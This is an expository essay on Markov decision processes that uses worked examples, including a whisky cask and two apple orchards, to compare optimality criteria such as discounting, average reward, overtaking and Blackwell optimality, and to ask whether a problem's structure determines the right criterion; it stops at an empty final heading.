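# Can the structure of a decision problem determine the correct optimality criterion?

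## What a Markov decision process contains and what it leaves open

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of repeated choices in a situation that changes with chance and with earlier choices. The mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the term in 1957. Operations researchers apply the model to stock levels and queues, and computer scientists use it as the standard model for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. An MDP describes what can happen, how likely it is and, usually, what reward each step brings. To call one plan of action the best, a person also needs an optimality criterion, a rule for ranking plans by the rewards or outcomes they produce. The question is whether a full enough description of the problem leaves only one correct criterion.

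Suppose that Ana and Ben own a cask of whisky that is worth nothing today and is certain to gain $1,000 in sale value every year. They can sell it once, at any time. They agree on these facts, but Ana discounts future money at 5% a year and Ben at 10%. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives the rule for such cases, which is to wait while the proportional growth rate of the reward exceeds the discount rate and collect when the two become equal. After τ years the cask is worth 1,000τ dollars and grows at a proportional rate of 1/τ, so the best time to sell, in years, is 1 divided by the discount rate. That is year 20 for Ana and year 10 for Ben, and neither has made an arithmetic error. The same disagreement arises in climate economics, where studies that use different discount rates recommend different policies. *Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges*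 cites the work of William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern on carbon taxes as the best example.

### The parts of the model

At each step of an MDP, the decision maker observes the state and picks one of the actions allowed in it. The system then moves to a new state, and the transition probability p(j | s, a) is the chance that this is state j after action a in state s. The step also yields a reward, a single number that is negative for a loss. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend on the past only through the present state and action. In the cask example, the state is the cask's age until the sale, the actions are waiting and selling, every transition is certain, and only the sale yields a reward.

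Chance plays a larger part in a two-state example from Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*. With names added for the actions, it looks like this:

| State | Action | What happens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hold | 80%: remain in 1, reward 5; 20%: move to 2, reward −5 | 3 |
| 1 | cash in | move to 2 for certain, reward 5 | 5 |
| 2 | sit | remain in 2 for certain, reward −5 | −5 |
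| 2 | try | 40%: move to 1, reward 20; 60%: remain in 2, reward −10 | 2 |

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. It may consult the clock or the whole history; a stationary policy depends on the current state alone. "Cash in when in state 1, try when in state 2" is stationary. Once someone has fixed a policy and a starting state, the model determines a reward stream, the sequence of rewards over time. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, works with the sequence of expected rewards, which for a stationary policy has the entries

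$$u_t = \left[P^{\,t-1} r\right]_s ,$$

where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, r lists the expected reward in each state, and s is the starting state. From state 1 the policy just described yields 5, 2, 3.2, 2.72, 2.91 and so on, and the entries settle towards 20/7, or about 2.86.

In the example, the best first action in state 1 depends on how many steps the decision maker counts, even though the probabilities and rewards stay the same. With one step to go, cashing in is best because it brings 5, while holding brings 3. With two steps to go, holding is best because it brings 3 now and an average of 4.4 from the last step, compared with 5 and 2 for cashing in. With three steps to go, cashing in is better again, by 10.2 to 9.96, and it remains better for every longer horizon.

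### Adding up the rewards

Those sums ran over a fixed number of steps. Many processes have no last step, and for them the textbooks offer three basic criteria. Write R<sub>t</sub> for the reward at step t, and E for the expected value when the system starts in state s and the decision maker follows policy π. The expected total reward is

$$v_{\text{total}}(\pi,s)=\lim_{N\to\infty} E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} R_t\right].$$

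The expected discounted reward multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, for each step of delay:

$$v_{\gamma}(\pi,s)=\lim_{N\to\infty} E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t\right].$$

The long-run average reward is the reward per step in the limit:

$$g(\pi,s)=\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} R_t\right].$$

The total is the most natural of these, but it does not always identify a best policy. It works when rewards eventually stop, as they do for a concert promoter who has no more tickets to sell after the night of the show (Van Roy, 2025, *Objectives*). In a process that never ends, a policy that keeps earning a positive amount per step has an infinite total. In the two-state example, cashing in and trying earns 20/7 per step in the long run, while holding and trying earns 8/3. The first policy earns about 0.19 more per step, but both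 totals are infinite, so they tie under this criterion. If rewards alternate between 2 and −2, the running total alternates between 2 and 0 and has no limit. Even when totals are finite, there may be no best policy. If Ana and Ben had a partner who refused to discount, that partner would find every sale date worse than the next, but never selling would bring nothing.

Discounting removes the infinities because, if no reward is larger than M in size, the discounted sum cannot exceed M/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, cashing in and trying is worth about 30.1, and holding and trying about 27.2. As Puterman and Chan explain, a discount factor of 0.95 means that the decision maker is indifferent between one unit of reward next step and 0.95 units now. They also interpret the discount factor as a probability of survival. Suppose the process stops after each step with probability 1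 − γ, whatever the decision maker does. A reward at step t then arrives only if the process has survived t − 1 chances to stop, which has probability γ<sup>t−1</sup>. The expected total reward up to the stop therefore equals the discounted sum.

Average reward suits systems that take many small steps over a long life. Van Roy's example is an internet switch that makes up to a hundred million decisions a second. The discount factor γ for such a system should be very close to 1, but nobody has a clear reason to pick a particular value, so Van Roy takes the limit. As γ approaches 1, the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average reward, at least for stationary policies in a process with finitely many states. Outside those conditions the average may not exist. In an exercise by Puterman and Chan, a policy alternates between collecting 2 per step and −2 per step, with each stretch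 three times as long as the one before, so the average keeps swinging between values near 1 and −1.

A more common problem is that the average ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. Every policy for the cask, including never selling it, has an average reward of zero, so the average does not reflect what Ana and Ben disagree about. Finer criteria for endless problems partly fix this.

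Different criteria can lead to the same policy. In the two-state example, cashing in and trying is optimal under the average-reward criterion and under discounting with any factor below 1. The choice of criterion matters only where it changes which policy is optimal, as it does for the cask.

All three formulas also assume indifference to risk, because each takes an expected value of plain rewards. Under any of them, $100 for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of $200 or nothing. Puterman and Chan start from a more general form, the expected value of a utility function u(R<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>, …) of the whole stream, and say that the decision maker chooses the function to reflect an attitude to risk and to time. Adding the square roots of the rewards makes the certain $100 better, while adding their squares makes the gamble better. They note that a policy that is optimal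 for one utility function need not be optimal for another. A football coach, for example, has more reason to gamble near the end of a game when behind than when ahead. The model therefore leaves open both the discount rate and whether a plain expected sum is the right thing to maximise. Proponents of the reward hypothesis hold that it is, for goals in general.

### What counts as structure

Whether the structure of a problem determines the criterion depends on what counts as "structure", and textbooks disagree even on what an MDP contains. Van Roy defines it as states, actions and transition probabilities, then adds rewards to express preferences. Puterman and Chan include rewards and the planning horizon, and call the result a Markov decision *problem* once a criterion is added. The University of Alberta's course notes, *Theoretical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, include the objective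 in the MDP and define the discounted version by five items: states, actions, transitions, rewards and γ. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) calls the bare process a "sequential decision process" and reserves "MDP" for the process together with rewards and a discount factor.

On the widest of these readings, structure includes the transitions, the rewards and a stated discount factor or horizon, so the thesis that structure determines the criterion is trivially true. If the specification of the cask problem includes "γ = 0.95, maximise the discounted sum", the correct criterion follows because whoever wrote the specification put it there. Ana and Ben would write different specifications and disagree about whose describes the problem they have. The Alberta notes discuss where the discount factor comes from and describe how one might work backwards to it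 from the number of future steps one wants to take into account, but acknowledge that the discounted objective may not faithfully capture the decision problem.

Some discount factors do represent facts, however, which makes the wide reading more tempting than it should be. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish an inherent discount factor, which is part of the environment's description, from an artificial one, which is part of the solution method and is imposed by an engineer to keep sums finite. The inherent kind covers both the risk that something outside the agent's control ends the process and the time value of rewards, including a person's simple preference for having things early.

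A yearly 5% risk that the cask bursts can go into the transition probabilities, as a 5% chance each year of moving to a "burst" state, and the discount factor can then be dropped. Ana and Ben could settle a disagreement about that risk by inspecting casks. A plain preference for early money does not belong in the transition probabilities. A horizon can likewise be either a fact about the problem or part of the criterion. The date of the concert determines when ticket sales stop, whereas a planner chooses to count only the next ten years.

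The dispute is therefore substantive on the two narrower readings of "structure". If structure means transitions only, a defender of the thesis has to derive from the probabilities both what is worth having and how to weigh it over time. Van Roy's treatment of the video game Tetris shows how difficult this is. The rules for falling blocks are compatible with either a reward for every completed row or no reward except a very large penalty when the game ends. Van Roy calls both natural, and the way the blocks move gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

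If structure means transitions and rewards, as in the cask problem and the two-state table, the defender starts with more and has to derive a discount factor, an average or some other rule from it. But part of the normative work has already been done, since a reward function records how desirable someone takes each step to be. How much has been done varies with the case. In an investment example, Van Roy first considers a reward equal to the amount of wealth a person consumes. That reward encourages policies that risk dire levels of consumption later, so he replaces it with a concave utility, which rises more slowly as consumption grows. The new rewards include an attitude to risk, which a person who reads only the finished numbers may mistake for a feature of the problem.

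### What structure might do

People who argue that structure matters to the choice of criterion may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that structure limits which criteria make sense. For example, total reward cannot rank policies whose totals are all infinite. Dewanto and Gallagher also point out that when a process ends in a permanent state with zero reward, every stationary policy has an average reward of zero, so the average cannot guide a choice. These results follow from mathematics and one value judgment, that a criterion should be able to distinguish between policies. They do not always settle which criterion to use. In the two-state example, ruling out the total still leaves the average and every discount factor from 0 up to 1.

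A different claim is that the structure of a decision problem predicts what an agent will do. Much of economics and psychology assumes discount rates, but Tannira and Bettencourt try to derive them from mortality, other hazards and the growth of rewards. If predators often kill an animal before a delayed meal arrives, we would expect it to strongly prefer an immediate meal. Tannira and Bettencourt acknowledge that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in humans and animals, and they add further mechanisms to account for the difference. Data on behaviour can confirm or refute their explanation.

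The most ambitious claim is that structure shows what an agent ought to do, and it is easy to confuse this with predicting what an agent will do. Tannira and Bettencourt call present-oriented behaviour under high hazards a rational response, not a defect of character. That may well be right, but the judgement relies on their starting premise that the quantity to maximise is the reward multiplied by the discount function. The hazard rates do not establish that premise. Pitis explicitly asks which approach to discounting is most sensible from a "normative" perspective, and observes that nobody had established that a fixed discount factor is suitable for general use, for instance as a model of human preferences. For the cask, a defender of the prescriptive claim would have to show Ben that selling in year 10 is a mistake, using only facts that he already accepts.

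## One problem on which the criteria disagree

The quarrel over the cask was between two people who both discount. In a smaller problem, people who refuse to discount also end up disagreeing, and some of them cannot choose at all. Suppose a grower can take over one of two apple orchards, named Early and Late, whose trees bear fruit only every second year. Early bears this year. Late bears next year, and its owner offers a single payment of c now to make up for the wait. Apart from the orchard story, this is a three-state process from Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, a variation on one by Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*:

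| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | take Early | 2 | rest year |
| start | take Late | c | crop year |
| rest year | no real choice | 0 | crop year |
| crop year | no real choice | 2 | rest year |

Chance plays no part, so each choice fixes the whole reward stream:

- Early: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
- Late: c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

Late's stream is c in the first year, followed by Early's stream. Both have an average reward of 1 per year, whatever c is. Under the average-reward criterion, the grower should therefore be indifferent between them, even if c is a million or minus a million.

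### Comparing running totals

The other undiscounted criteria look at how far one stream is ahead of the other. Write u for Early's stream and v for Late's. Early's lead after T years is

$$D_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-v_t)=\begin{cases}2-c & \text{if } T \text{ is odd}\\ -c & \text{if } T \text{ is even.}\end{cases}$$

The overtaking criterion ranks u at least as high as v if

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} D_T\ \ge\ 0,$$

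which means that u's running total is eventually never lower than v's, apart from differences that vanish. According to Schochetman and Smith (2004), in *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization*, it came into economics in the 1960s through Gale and von Weizsäcker. It has an obvious appeal, since it is hard to object to a policy that gets ahead and stays ahead. If c is 0 or less, Early never falls behind and is optimal. If c is 2 or more, the same holds for Late. But when c lies strictly between 0 and 2, Early is ahead after every odd year and behind after every even year, forever. Neither stream ranks at least as high as the other, so the grower has no optimal policy.

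Schochetman and Smith call a criterion overselective when no policy meets it, and underselective when it fails to tell policies apart. Under a weaker version of overtaking, common in studies of economic growth, a policy is optimal as long as no other policy strictly beats it. Jonsson notes that this version makes both choices optimal for every c between 0 and 2. The grower now has an optimal policy but still no reason to choose one orchard over the other.

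In 1966 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott proposed averaging the leads instead. Under the resulting criterion, average overtaking, u ranks at least as high as v if

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t\ \ge\ 0.$$

Half of the leads are 2 − c and the other half are −c, so their long-run average is 1 − c. The grower should take Early if c is below 1 and Late if c is above 1. At exactly 1 the two are equally good, so a payment equal to an average year's yield makes up for a one-year delay. Whether that is the right amount depends on the axioms behind the criterion.

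### Discounting and its limit

With a discount factor γ, Early is worth 2 + 2γ² + 2γ⁴ + …, which comes to 2/(1 − γ²). Late is worth c plus γ times the same amount. Early's discounted lead is therefore

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{2}{1-\gamma^{2}}-c=\frac{2}{1+\gamma}-c ,$$

and Early is better when c is below 2/(1 + γ). This threshold is 2 for someone who cares only about the current year, and it falls towards 1 as γ approaches 1. If c is 1 or less, everyone who discounts takes Early, and if c is above 2 everyone takes Late. Between those values the answer depends on γ.

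Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, treated the undiscounted problem as the limiting case of discounted ones. Two criteria come from this idea. The weaker is 1-optimality, which ranks u at least as high as v if

$$\liminf_{\gamma\to 1^-}\ \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}(u_t-v_t)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

In the orchard problem the limit is 1 − c, the same as under average overtaking. The two agree because the problem has finitely many states and actions.

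Other authors call the same criterion 0-discount optimality or bias optimality. A policy's bias is the one-off amount by which its total reward exceeds what it would earn at its long-run average rate. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define it by subtracting the average reward from each step's reward, adding up the remainders, and taking the long-run average of the running totals. For Early, the remainders are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the bias is 1/2. For Late, the running totals alternate between c − 1 and c, so the bias is c − 1/2. A simpler definition, used in *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019), takes the limit of the running totals themselves, which does not exist here because the totals keep alternating.

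The bias matters for γ near 1 because of an expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher trace back to Blackwell. For a stationary policy in a finite problem,

$$v_\gamma=\frac{\text{average reward}}{1-\gamma}+\text{bias}+\text{a remainder that vanishes as } \gamma\to 1 .$$

The average takes priority over the bias because its term grows without bound. When two policies have the same average, as Early and Late do, the bias determines which ranks higher.

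Blackwell optimality is slightly stricter than 1-optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to 1. The two criteria disagree at c = 1, where Early's discounted lead is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). That lead is positive for every γ below 1, so only Early is Blackwell optimal. But the lead tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the two choices are equal under 1-optimality.

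### The choices when the payment is 1.2

Suppose now that the owner of Late offers 1.2.

| Criterion | Early is optimal if | Comparison at c = 1.2 | Choice at c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | c is any number | both earn 1 per year | either |
| Overtaking | c ≤ 0 | Early's lead alternates between 0.8 and −1.2 | no optimal policy |
| Average overtaking | c ≤ 1 | Early's average lead is −0.2 | Late |
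| 1-optimality | c ≤ 1 | Early's discounted lead tends to −0.2 | Late |
| Blackwell optimality | c ≤ 1 | Late is better for every γ above 2/3 | Late |
| Discounting, γ = 0.5 | c ≤ 1.33 | Early 2.67, Late 2.53 | Early |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | c ≤ 1.05 | Early 10.53, Late 10.67 | Late |
| Total over 9 years | c ≤ 2 | Early 10, Late 9.2 | Early |
| Total over 10 years | c ≤ 0 | Early 10, Late 11.2 | Late |

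The discounted answer switches at γ = 2/3, where 2/(1 + γ) = 1.2. With a finite horizon, Early is better when the number of years is odd and Late is better when it is even. In the earlier problem of holding or cashing in, the best first action stopped changing once there were three or more steps to go, but here it keeps changing however long the horizon is. Predtetchinski, Flesch and Solan point out that a strategy that is optimal over an infinite horizon need not be optimal over finite ones. In the orchard problem at c = 1.2, this is true of any choice, since each is worse at every second horizon.

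Nearly all of the disagreement comes down to a single number. Suppose that the process stops at some unknown year, and let q be the probability that this year is odd. Early's expected lead when it stops is

$$q(2-c)+(1-q)(-c)=2q-c ,$$

so at c = 1.2 the grower should take Early if q is above 0.6. If γ is read as a yearly chance of survival, q equals 1/(1 + γ), which is about 0.67 for γ = 0.5 and 0.53 for γ = 0.9. Average overtaking and 1-optimality give the same ranking as q = 1/2. A fixed horizon makes q either 1 or 0. Overtaking ranks Early at least as high as Late only if Early is not behind for any value of q, which is why it so often gives no answer. Average reward divides the lead by the number of years before taking the limit, and nothing of the lead survives.

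This also shows that a finite horizon is not just a rough version of discounting. Every discount factor between 0 and 1 makes q larger than 1/2, so at c = 0.5 Early is better under all of them. Early is also better under all the limiting criteria that give a strict answer, but a grower with a ten-year lease should take Late.

### What the example proves

The transitions and rewards are the same in every row of the table, but discounting at 0.5 ranks Early strictly above Late, and discounting at 0.9 reverses the order. Both criteria are well defined, and neither ranking depends on an error. Transitions and rewards alone therefore do not imply one ranking of policies, so any argument from them to a single criterion needs another premise.

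That premise might be a fact, for example that the lease runs for exactly nine years. In that case, the infinite streams describe the wrong problem, and Early is better for a grower who wants the largest total. We must still assume that the grower wants the largest total, because a grower with a nine-year lease could prefer early money to late money.

The premise might also concern what the rewards measure. Jonsson allows them to be either payouts to one consumer who lives forever or the utilities of successive generations, and the table of states, actions and rewards is the same in both cases. A grower who discounts her own income may think it wrong to discount the welfare of her great-grandchildren. In an earlier version of his paper, Jonsson observes that when rewards stand for future generations, fairness and sustainability have traditionally ruled out both discounting and average reward.

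The example does not prove that all the criteria are equally good. Two criteria can conflict because one of them is wrong, and someone may yet find a convincing argument that γ = 0.5 is an error, or that a criterion is useless if it leaves the grower without an optimal policy. Such arguments could in principle eliminate every row but one. They would have to rely on something besides the transitions and rewards, which are the same in every row.

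### The case against average reward, and for it

Average reward is the obvious criterion to eliminate first. Jonsson calls it the most easily criticised criterion because, as with the cask, improvements in any finite number of periods do not affect it. In *Bias Optimality*, Lewis and Puterman give an even simpler example than the orchards. A decision maker chooses between 100 and 1 now, and then receives 1 per step forever. The average is 1 either way, but they think any rational decision maker would take the 100.

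Lewis and Puterman describe a warehouse manager who reorders stock when it falls below some level and has found several reorder rules with the lowest possible long-run average cost. The manager could follow any ordering policy for a finite time, however wasteful, then switch to one of these rules and still achieve the lowest average cost. Zhang and Cao (2009) call the average-cost criterion "extremely underselective" for this reason.

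The complaint relies on the value judgement that a larger reward at one step makes a stream better if nothing else changes. Hardly anyone would reject that judgement when the choice is between 100 and 1. But it does not follow that average reward is a bad guide wherever engineers use it.

Feinberg and Shwartz, in the introduction to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the criterion as very important for applications. The defence is that one-off amounts become a negligible share of the total if the process runs long enough. After a million steps, Early and Late have each brought in about a million, and with c = 1.2 their totals differ by at most 1.2. But the time this takes depends on the size of the one-off amount. If c were a million, Late's total after a million steps would still be about twice Early's.

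Dewanto and Gallagher's further defence, that average reward is already the most selective criterion when every stationary policy keeps returning to every state, goes too far, because average reward can still miss a one-off difference in reward. Suppose state 2 gives no reward and leads back to state 1. In state 1, one action gives a reward of 2 and always leads to state 2, while the other gives 1.5 and is equally likely to lead to state 2 or stay in state 1. Both policies keep returning to both states and average 1 per step. From state 1, however, the action with reward 2 gives the larger discounted sum for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and it has the higher bias, at 1/2 against 1/3.

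Bias and the other refinements help only when the averages are exactly equal. Suppose Early's crops were worth 2.002 each and Late's still 2. Early would then average 0.001 more per year, and overtaking, average overtaking, 1-optimality and Blackwell optimality would all favour it, however large the payment for taking Late. Nobody can confirm exact equality from data, either. Boone and Tuynman study a case in which one policy averages 2 and the other 2 + θ, with θ unknown. The bias breaks the tie if θ is zero, but no statistical test can establish that it is. They construct a learning method that treats near-ties as ties. Its chance of recommending the wrong policy shrinks to zero, but in a case like this one it can never certify that its current recommendation is right.

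If taking Late earned a reward of 1,000, Early's extra 0.001 per step would take about a million steps to catch up. Van Roy's internet switch gets through a million steps in a hundredth of a second, so an engineer can safely ignore a loss of that kind, but a million steps would take the grower a million years.

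## What the structure does settle

In some processes, the transitions and rewards narrow the choice of criterion, although they did not determine a single one for the orchards. How much they narrow it depends largely on whether the process must end, whether it has finitely many states, and where it settles in the long run.

### Processes that must end

Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, regards the total reward as the natural criterion when the process takes finitely many steps along most of its paths. Suppose there are finitely many states, including a terminal state with zero reward that every policy reaches with probability 1. Then, for some number of steps n and some probability p > 0, the process ends within the next n steps with probability at least p, whatever the current state and policy. It therefore lasts at most n/p steps on average. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value,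 no expected total can exceed Mn/p.

The cask fails these conditions because it can reach infinitely many ages and an owner who never sells never ends the process. With infinitely many states, the expected total can be infinite even if the process is certain to end. For example, a machine that earns 1 a day and is still running on day t with probability 1/t is certain to break down, but its expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Feinberg's more general requirement is that the expected sum of the positive rewards is finite for every policy and every starting state.

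Finite totals make policies comparable, but they can leave ties that some people would want to break. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example with two routes to the terminal state, each worth 2 in total. One gives its reward sooner, so it is better under every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Knowing that the process will end does not settle whether earlier reward is better.

### A constant chance of ending

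Discounting fits into this picture through the reading of γ as a chance of survival. If the process continues after each step with probability γ, whatever the state and action, and T is its last step, then for bounded rewards

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\right]=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}P(T\ge t)\,E[R_t]=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}E[R_t].$$

Feinberg reaches the same result by adding a state called the "grave", which works like the burst state for the cask, and then dropping the discount factor.

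The first equality assumes that the decision maker's actions don't affect when the process ends. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the state or the action. If Late stood on a flood plain and Early did not, no single γ would describe both orchards. The grower would have to put the two risks into the transition probabilities and maximise the total.

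The derivation also starts from the total. Suppose the grower's lease has a 90% chance of renewal each year, and the owner of Late again offers 1.2. A grower who wants the largest expected total should discount at 0.9 and take Late, since Early is better only when c is below 1.05. But another grower might want the highest expected income *per year of the lease*, perhaps because she will be judged on her yearly average. She divides Early's lead after T years by T before taking the expectation, and prefers Early when

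$$c<\frac{\ln\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}},$$

which is about 1.28 for γ = 0.9. She takes Early. The two growers agree about the lease, the trees and the payment, and the renewal probability serves as a discount factor only for the one who wanted the total.

### Averages that do not depend on the start

For a process that never ends, the long-run average reward can depend on where it begins. Suppose two towns have no road between them, and one pays workers 1 a day while the other pays 3. A worker's average is then 1 or 3, depending on the town they start in. This can't happen if the MDP is *unichain*. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once it has entered, and in which it keeps returning to every state. An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy produces exactly one recurrent class. The process then spends only a finite time outside that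 class, which doesn't affect the long-run average, so each such policy has the same average from every starting state.

The orchard problem is unichain, because both choices lead to the same alternation of rest years and crop years. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) notes that checking whether a problem is unichain is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. A different condition, that some policy leads from any state to any other, settles less. A single policy may still have different averages from different starts, but the best achievable average is the same from every start, because the decision maker can always travel to the best part of the process first.

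The unichain condition thus gives each policy a single score, but it does not settle whether to maximise that score. In the grower's problem, for example, no payment for Late affected the average.

### Where average and discounted value meet

A theorem by Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, may seem to make the choice between averaging and discounting unimportant. Hutter allows any bounded stream of rewards r<sub>i</sub>, whether or not an MDP produced it, and any positive weights w<sub>i</sub> that never increase and have a finite sum. Geometric discounting is the case w<sub>i</sub> = γ<sup>i</sup>. He compares the average of the first m rewards with the weighted average of all rewards from step k onwards:

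$$U_m=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i,\qquad V_k=\frac{\sum_{i\ge k}w_i r_i}{\sum_{i\ge k}w_i}.$$

If U<sub>m</sub> has a limit as m grows and V<sub>k</sub> has a limit as k grows, the two limits are equal.

Whether both limits exist depends on how far ahead the weights look. Hutter measures this by the remaining weight divided by the current weight,

$$H_k=\frac{\sum_{i\ge k}w_i}{w_k},$$

a close relative of the effective horizon, the number of steps after which half of the remaining weight is used up. If H<sub>k</sub> grows at least in proportion to k, a limit for the average guarantees one for the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the guarantee runs from the discounted value to the average. Under geometric discounting H<sub>k</sub> stays at 1/(1 − γ), so only the guarantee from discounted value to average holds. Early's stream of 2, 0, 2, 0, … is a case where the other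 one fails. Its average is 1, but with γ = 0.9 its discounted value swings between 1.05 and 0.95 forever, depending on whether a crop year or a rest year comes next.

With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), H<sub>k</sub> equals k + 1 and both guarantees hold. The average and the discounted value of either orchard now converge to 1. But V<sub>k</sub> for large k is the value of the stream seen from a distant year, and the grower has to choose in year 1. In that year, Early has the higher discounted value whenever c is below about 1.55, whereas the average is the same for both orchards at every c. The theorem equates two long-run values of a single stream, but the two criteria can still rank the grower's options differently in year 1.

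Hutter favours weights of this kind because they make an agent more farsighted in proportion to its age, without anyone choosing a time scale in advance. This reason does not come from the rewards or transitions. It also leaves the choice of ε open, since weights of k<sup>−(1+ε)</sup> have a horizon proportional to k for every positive ε.

### Agreement among the very patient

In a finite MDP, people who discount little enough always agree on at least one policy. Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the reasoning. For a given γ, the values of a stationary policy solve the linear equations

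$$v=r+\gamma P v,$$

so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, which means that it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. For each γ, some policy that never randomises and looks only at the current state is optimal, and a finite problem has only finitely many of these. There is therefore a last point below 1 at which any two of them change places. A policy that is optimal for one γ beyond that point is optimal for all of them.

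The cask example shows why finiteness matters. The best sale date is 1 divided by the discount rate, which goes to infinity as the rate falls to zero, so no date is best for all sufficiently patient owners. The same problem can arise even when gains are bounded. In an example of Hutter's, an agent can wait as long as it likes and then collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k at step k. The reward grows with each step but never reaches 1, and the limiting policy is to wait forever and earn nothing.

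When states and actions are finite, people who do not discount at all also need not choose between average overtaking and 1-optimality. Lippman showed in 1969 that the two criteria then have the same optimal policies. The reason is easiest to see for two stationary policies with the same average reward. Jonsson shows that the lead of one over the other is a repeating pattern plus a part that converges. The long-run average of such a lead equals the limit of the discounted difference. In infinite problems, every average overtaking optimal policy is still 1-optimal, but a 1-optimal policy may not be average overtaking optimal.

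### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the smallest number such that, for every γ between it and 1, the discounted optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. With a payment of 1.2 for Late, it is 2/3. A grower who has decided that γ should be above 2/3 doesn't need to choose between 0.9 and 0.99, because both give the same optimal policies.

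It is easy to mistake this threshold for the point from which a Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, a decision maker chooses among three actions with discounted values

$$1,\qquad 6\gamma-8\gamma^2,\qquad \tfrac{8}{3}\gamma-\tfrac{16}{9}\gamma^2 .$$

The action worth 1 is optimal up to γ = 1/4, is worse than the second action between 1/4 and 1/2, and is optimal again from 1/2 onwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth 1. Someone who solves the problem with that γ may pick the third action, which is worse for every larger γ, so the threshold is 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that even with only two policies, which one is optimal can switch any number of times, at any chosen values of γ, before one stays optimal for all larger γ.

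Small changes in the rewards can change the threshold substantially. For a payment c between 1 and 2, the threshold is 2/c − 1, which is about 0.98 at c = 1.01 and approaches 1 as c approaches 1. So no value of γ is safe for every problem with a given number of states. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a general bound for problems whose probabilities and rewards are fractions with a known common denominator. For the orchards at c = 1.2, with the rewards multiplied by 5 to make them whole numbers, their bound guarantees that γ is large enough only if γ is within about 4 × 10<sup>−22</sup> of 1.

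*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the bounds but also shows that some thresholds are very close to 1. It constructs processes with n states in which 1/(1 − threshold) grows like M<sup>n−1</sup>, where M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities. With ten states and probabilities in tenths, M<sup>n−1</sup> is a billion.

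The transitions and rewards determine the threshold, but not whether anyone's γ should lie above it. A grower who wants the largest expected total and whose lease has a 50% chance of renewal each year should use γ = 0.5 and take Early. If she used 0.9 because it lies above the threshold, she would choose the orchard with the smaller expected total.

### Criteria that give an answer

Perhaps a criterion should have to be usable, since people consult one in order to choose. Schochetman and Smith look for a criterion that is neither overselective nor underselective, so that some policies are optimal but most are not. At c = 1.2, this requirement counts against overtaking, under which the grower has no optimal policy, and against average reward, under which both policies are optimal. Jonsson notes that overtaking can fail in this way even in ergodic processes, so the problem is not limited to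 two orchards with alternating crops.

For problems without chance, Schochetman and Smith propose *efficiency* as the criterion. A plan is efficient if, for every state it passes through, no other plan reaches that state by the same time at lower cost. They prove that efficient plans exist under mild conditions. If per-period costs also shrink to zero and the decision maker can get from any state onto any feasible path within a bounded time, every efficient plan is overtaking optimal.

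The grower cannot move between states as freely. Early and Late are never in the same state in the same year, so each is trivially the best way to reach the states it passes through, and both are efficient whatever the payment. A criterion that separates plans well in one process may not separate them at all in another, so this test cannot certify a criterion for every process.

Having a solution is no evidence that a criterion is correct. Discounting passes the test at c = 1.2 for every γ except 2/3, where the orchards tie, so the test allows both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, which recommend different orchards. The test would also pass the rule "make the discounted reward as *small* as possible", which nobody accepts. In a finite MDP, that rule always has an optimal stationary policy, and it separates policies exactly as finely as ordinary discounting does.

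The lack of a best option also doesn't show that a criterion is wrong. If the cask's owner does not discount, she has no best sale date, but she can still rank any two dates. She needs another rule to decide when a date is good enough, but she does not have to start discounting.

### Criteria that recursion can handle

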